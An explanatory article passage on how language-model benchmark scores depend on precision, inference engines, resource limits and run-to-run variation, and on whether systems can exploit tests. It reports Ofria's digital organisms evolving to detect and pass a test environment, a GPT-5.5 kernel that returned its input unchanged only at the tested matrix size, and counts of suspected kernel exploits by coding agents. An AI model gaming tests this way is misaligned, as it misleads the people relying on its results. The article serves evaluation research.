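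Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences in output to batch size. It says the kernels are repeatable but add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. It disputes a common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. The lab's explanation fits the results of Yuan and colleagues, who varied the batch size themselves. The Feynman experiment measured wording, not accuracy, and both birthplaces are correct.

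### Engines and memory limits

Some of the largest differences come from software. Pape and colleagues compared five inference engines with a reference program, keeping the parameters, prompts, number format and GPU the same. They tested five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks. The widest gap was 16.6 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Ollama engine scored 61.9 per cent, while the other four engines and the reference scored between 73.5 and 78.5. For Qwen3 4B, all six programs scored within 0.4 points of one another on the same problems.

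Pape and colleagues trace the differences to rounding and to default settings that engines apply to the token probabilities. A user can correct the defaults, so the figure of 16.6 points does not measure the effect of rounding alone.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, found a similar mixture of causes in three models of about a billion parameters. LangChain, a framework that adds its own handling of prompts, changed a Llama model's scores by an average of 4.9 points, although the parameters and the engine were the same. The engine vLLM barely affected the Llama and Gemma models but changed a Qwen model's scores by 2.5 points, which they attribute to its kernels. They estimate that the choice of framework accounts for roughly 39 per cent of the variability a user sees with default settings.

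An overall score can hide changes in individual answers. Where Pape and colleagues found the widest gap between Ollama and the reference program, the two gave different answers to 27 per cent of the questions. The score understated these changes because some turned wrong answers into right ones or into other wrong ones. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) makes the same point about diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually refining it. The paper varies precision, GPU type and batch size.

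Coding agents, which write and run programs over many steps, depend on still more of their surroundings. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings for memory and processor limits. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended limits strictly enforced.

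Part of that gain came from fewer crashes. As resources rose to three times the recommended amount, crashes fell from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent of tasks, but the success rate did not change by more than chance would explain. Beyond that point, crashes fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4, so the extra resources were helping the agent to solve tasks. In one task, some models began by installing large statistical libraries and ran out of memory under tight limits, while others wrote the mathematical code themselves. A single score on such a test therefore reflects both a model's ability and how sparingly it uses resources. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software faults to repair, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

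Agents' results vary from run to run even when nobody deliberately changes the set-up. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified from three models. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. Standard deviations were above 1.5 points even under greedy decoding.

### Dependence without selection

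These studies show that scores depend on properties outside a model's mathematical description. Exploitation also requires that selection favoured this dependence, which the studies don't show. When two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks. That is enough to explain the changed answers, and a change can lower a score as easily as raise it. The training runs that collapse when two engines round differently show the same kind of sensitivity.

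If training had selected parameters that exploit the rounding on the type of GPU it used, accuracy should be highest on that type and lower on other types or in more exact arithmetic. A standard deviation across set-ups cannot reveal this pattern, because it does not record which set-ups scored higher. Even consistently higher accuracy on that type of GPU could be a by-product of training rather than something it selected for.

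A model can depend completely on a number format without gaining anything from it. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B produced infinite or undefined values on two benchmarks when run in FP16, so the researchers reran it in 32 bits. Some numbers inside the model were presumably too large for FP16. If the model was trained in a format with a wider range, training would not have penalised such large numbers.

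### Organisms that stopped for the test

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University encountered a much clearer case of selection acting on a test in his work with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to frequent mutations, and faster replication would have confused the results. He therefore had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

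The organisms' replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating in response. The system therefore classified them as slow replicators and returned them to the population, where they replicated quickly.

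Ofria first tried to fix the test environment by giving it random inputs, drawn from the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but rates continued to rise because the organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

The test eliminated half the mutants, but each mutant faced it only once, while the faster replication could benefit its descendants in every generation. A lineage that gained 10 per cent per generation would make up the loss in eight generations, provided that few of its members mutated again and had to be retested.

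His second fix worked. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This measured the organisms in their normal environment, so they no longer had a separate test to detect or pass by luck.

The response to the constant inputs meets all three conditions for exploitation. Survival depended on the inputs, Ofria had not meant them to matter, and the test deleted fast replicators that failed to respond to them. Organisms that happened to stop replicating at the right moment left more descendants, so the response could evolve without any understanding of the test.

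Throughout the organisms' evolution, Ofria's test determined which of them survived, whereas a benchmark run once on a language model after training does not shape the model. It could shape models if developers repeatedly used its results to decide which ones to keep. The studies of precision and engines cannot show whether models respond to tests as the organisms did, because they compare one set-up with another rather than a recognisable test with ordinary use.

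A closer parallel comes from published kernel audits, in which GPT-5.5 wrote a false ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged only when the matrix had the exact size used in the test. This shows that a language model can write a program that behaves differently during a test when the prompt describes that test, but not that the model itself behaves differently when tested.

### How often does this happen?

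Ofria's story comes from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, who call it a "greatest hits". They chose 32 of the 90 anecdotes submitted, which shows how selective they were, not how often exploitation occurs. A case was submitted only if an experimenter noticed something odd, worked out the cause and sent it in, so the 90 submissions could represent one run in ten or one in a million.

The collection could also understate the problem. An exploit that produces a plausible result may go unnoticed, and Lehman and colleagues note that researchers tend to fix bugs and move on without publishing them. The diversity of the anecdotes is good evidence that surprises can happen in many kinds of system. Lehman and colleagues write that it highlights how common such surprises are, but it doesn't show how often they happen in any one kind. Many of the anecdotes concern badly chosen scores or resemblances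 to biology rather than faults in software or hardware.

Some studies count cases against a known total, but they count different things. The newest, *AgentLens* (2026), covers 1,815 runs by coding agents based on eight models. Of the runs that passed their tests, 10.7 per cent were "Lucky Passes", in which the agent had, for example, retried blindly or failed to check its work. The share ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 per cent between models. It measures working method rather than exploitation, because an agent can repair a program correctly after blind retries.

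| Study | Cases | Total | What the cases are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garvie and colleagues | 10 | 10 controllers evolved on half a chip | Failures on the other half |
| Lin and colleagues | 14.5% | Kernels submitted by coding agents | Suspected exploits |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 (0.9%) | 453 kernels still faster than PyTorch after corrections | Kernels that reviewers judged to be hacks |
| *AgentLens* | 10.7% | Passing runs by coding agents | Poor working method |

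The ten failures measure dependence on one half of a chip, and that dependence may have been a by-product. The two kernel figures come closest to a rate of exploitation, but they differ by a factor of about 16. They came from different searches, and Zhang and colleagues counted hacks only after stricter tests had removed many faulty kernels. Each figure therefore applies only to its own search and checker, and averaging the two would not give a general rate.

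### The case for trusting scores

Digital design suppresses most of the physical variation that Thompson's circuit used. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same multiplication of two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. Differences between runs of a language model come mainly from the order and precision of the calculations that software specifies. A model therefore cannot rely on effects such as stray capacitance, as long as the chip works correctly.

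Gradient training also has no direct way to build on rounding, and the measured effects often don't change practical conclusions. Pape and colleagues made 20 comparisons between an engine and the reference program on one benchmark, and the models ranked in the same order in 19 of them. In the exception, LMDeploy scored two models only half a point apart. But accuracy may not be the only concern, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's vulnerability to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers varied by 8.9 points between engines.

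Experimenters can also repair many faults once they know about them. Within weeks of the Feynman experiment, LMSYS announced in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that the engine SGLang could use kernels whose results don't depend on batch size. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the benchmark's memory, processor and time limits. They also fixed 19 tasks with unreliable or badly specified instructions, environments or checkers, and removed eight more, two of them because solutions had become public.

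These points are strongest for hardware and weakest for tests. A clock keeps stray voltages from affecting a calculation, but it can't stop a system from exploiting a checker that accepts wrong answers or a test environment whose inputs never change. Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee that the first repair will work, as Ofria's random inputs and the patched model of carbon showed.

Most of the numbers on rounding and engines also come from models with at most 30 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues caution that much larger models and other types of hardware may behave differently.

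### The hardware lottery

Hardware can also influence which methods succeed, even when no single system exploits it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses the term for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to the matrix multiplications that deep networks need. Progress came after researchers began training networks on GPUs, which were designed for graphics. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to classify cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

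An idea can also do badly because it does not suit the available hardware. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

Her claim concerns choices that researchers make over decades. They rely deliberately on fast matrix multiplication, which is in every GPU's specification. A network that became popular because of GPUs may give nearly the same answers on any other processor, only more slowly. The hardware lottery therefore gives little reason to doubt an individual score, but it affects comparisons between methods. If two methods each run for a week on the same GPUs, the result shows which is better on GPUs, and the other might have done better on a different chip.

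### What to state and what to vary

An evaluation report should give enough detail for someone else to reproduce the combination behind the score:

- the exact version of the model, the inference engine and the evaluation harness
- the number format, the type and number of GPUs, and the batch size
- the prompt format and the settings for generating text, including defaults
- for agents, the time limit, the guaranteed memory and processor allowance, and the point at which the system stops a program for exceeding it
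- the number of runs and the spread between them.

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* is a good example of reporting test conditions. It specifies Tesla T4 GPUs, a batch size of one, a maximum input of 4,096 tokens and a random seed, and notes which model needed 32-bit arithmetic. Terminal-Bench's version numbers show which old results remain comparable. A change in the first digit means developers must run their models again, a change in the second means they need only regrade the old runs, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid.

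Repeated runs show whether a difference between models exceeds the variation between runs. If scores from single runs have a standard deviation s, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference d between two models requires about 16s²/d² runs of each. With s = 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points requires nine runs of each model, and detecting a difference of 1 point requires 36. The formula covers only variation between runs on the same tasks, and a different set of tasks might change the result. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below 3 points on coding-agent benchmarks unless the test set-ups are documented and matched.

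For a single run with greedy decoding, Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic. It roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so they also offer a method that stores parameters in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which saves 34 per cent of the memory. Either approach makes a score easier to reproduce, but the score still comes from one set-up. If users will run the model in BF16 on a busy server, the 32-bit score is for a slightly different system. Evaluators should therefore also test the model in the formats and engines that people will use.

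Testing every combination is rarely practical, since even two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs, three batch sizes and five engines make 60 set-ups. It is more useful to vary the properties most likely to change in use, along with any regularities in the test that a solution could have learned, such as fixed inputs or a fixed order of questions. If developers used the test to choose between versions of a model, they should say how many they tried and measure the chosen one again with new questions, on a set-up they did not use to make the choice.
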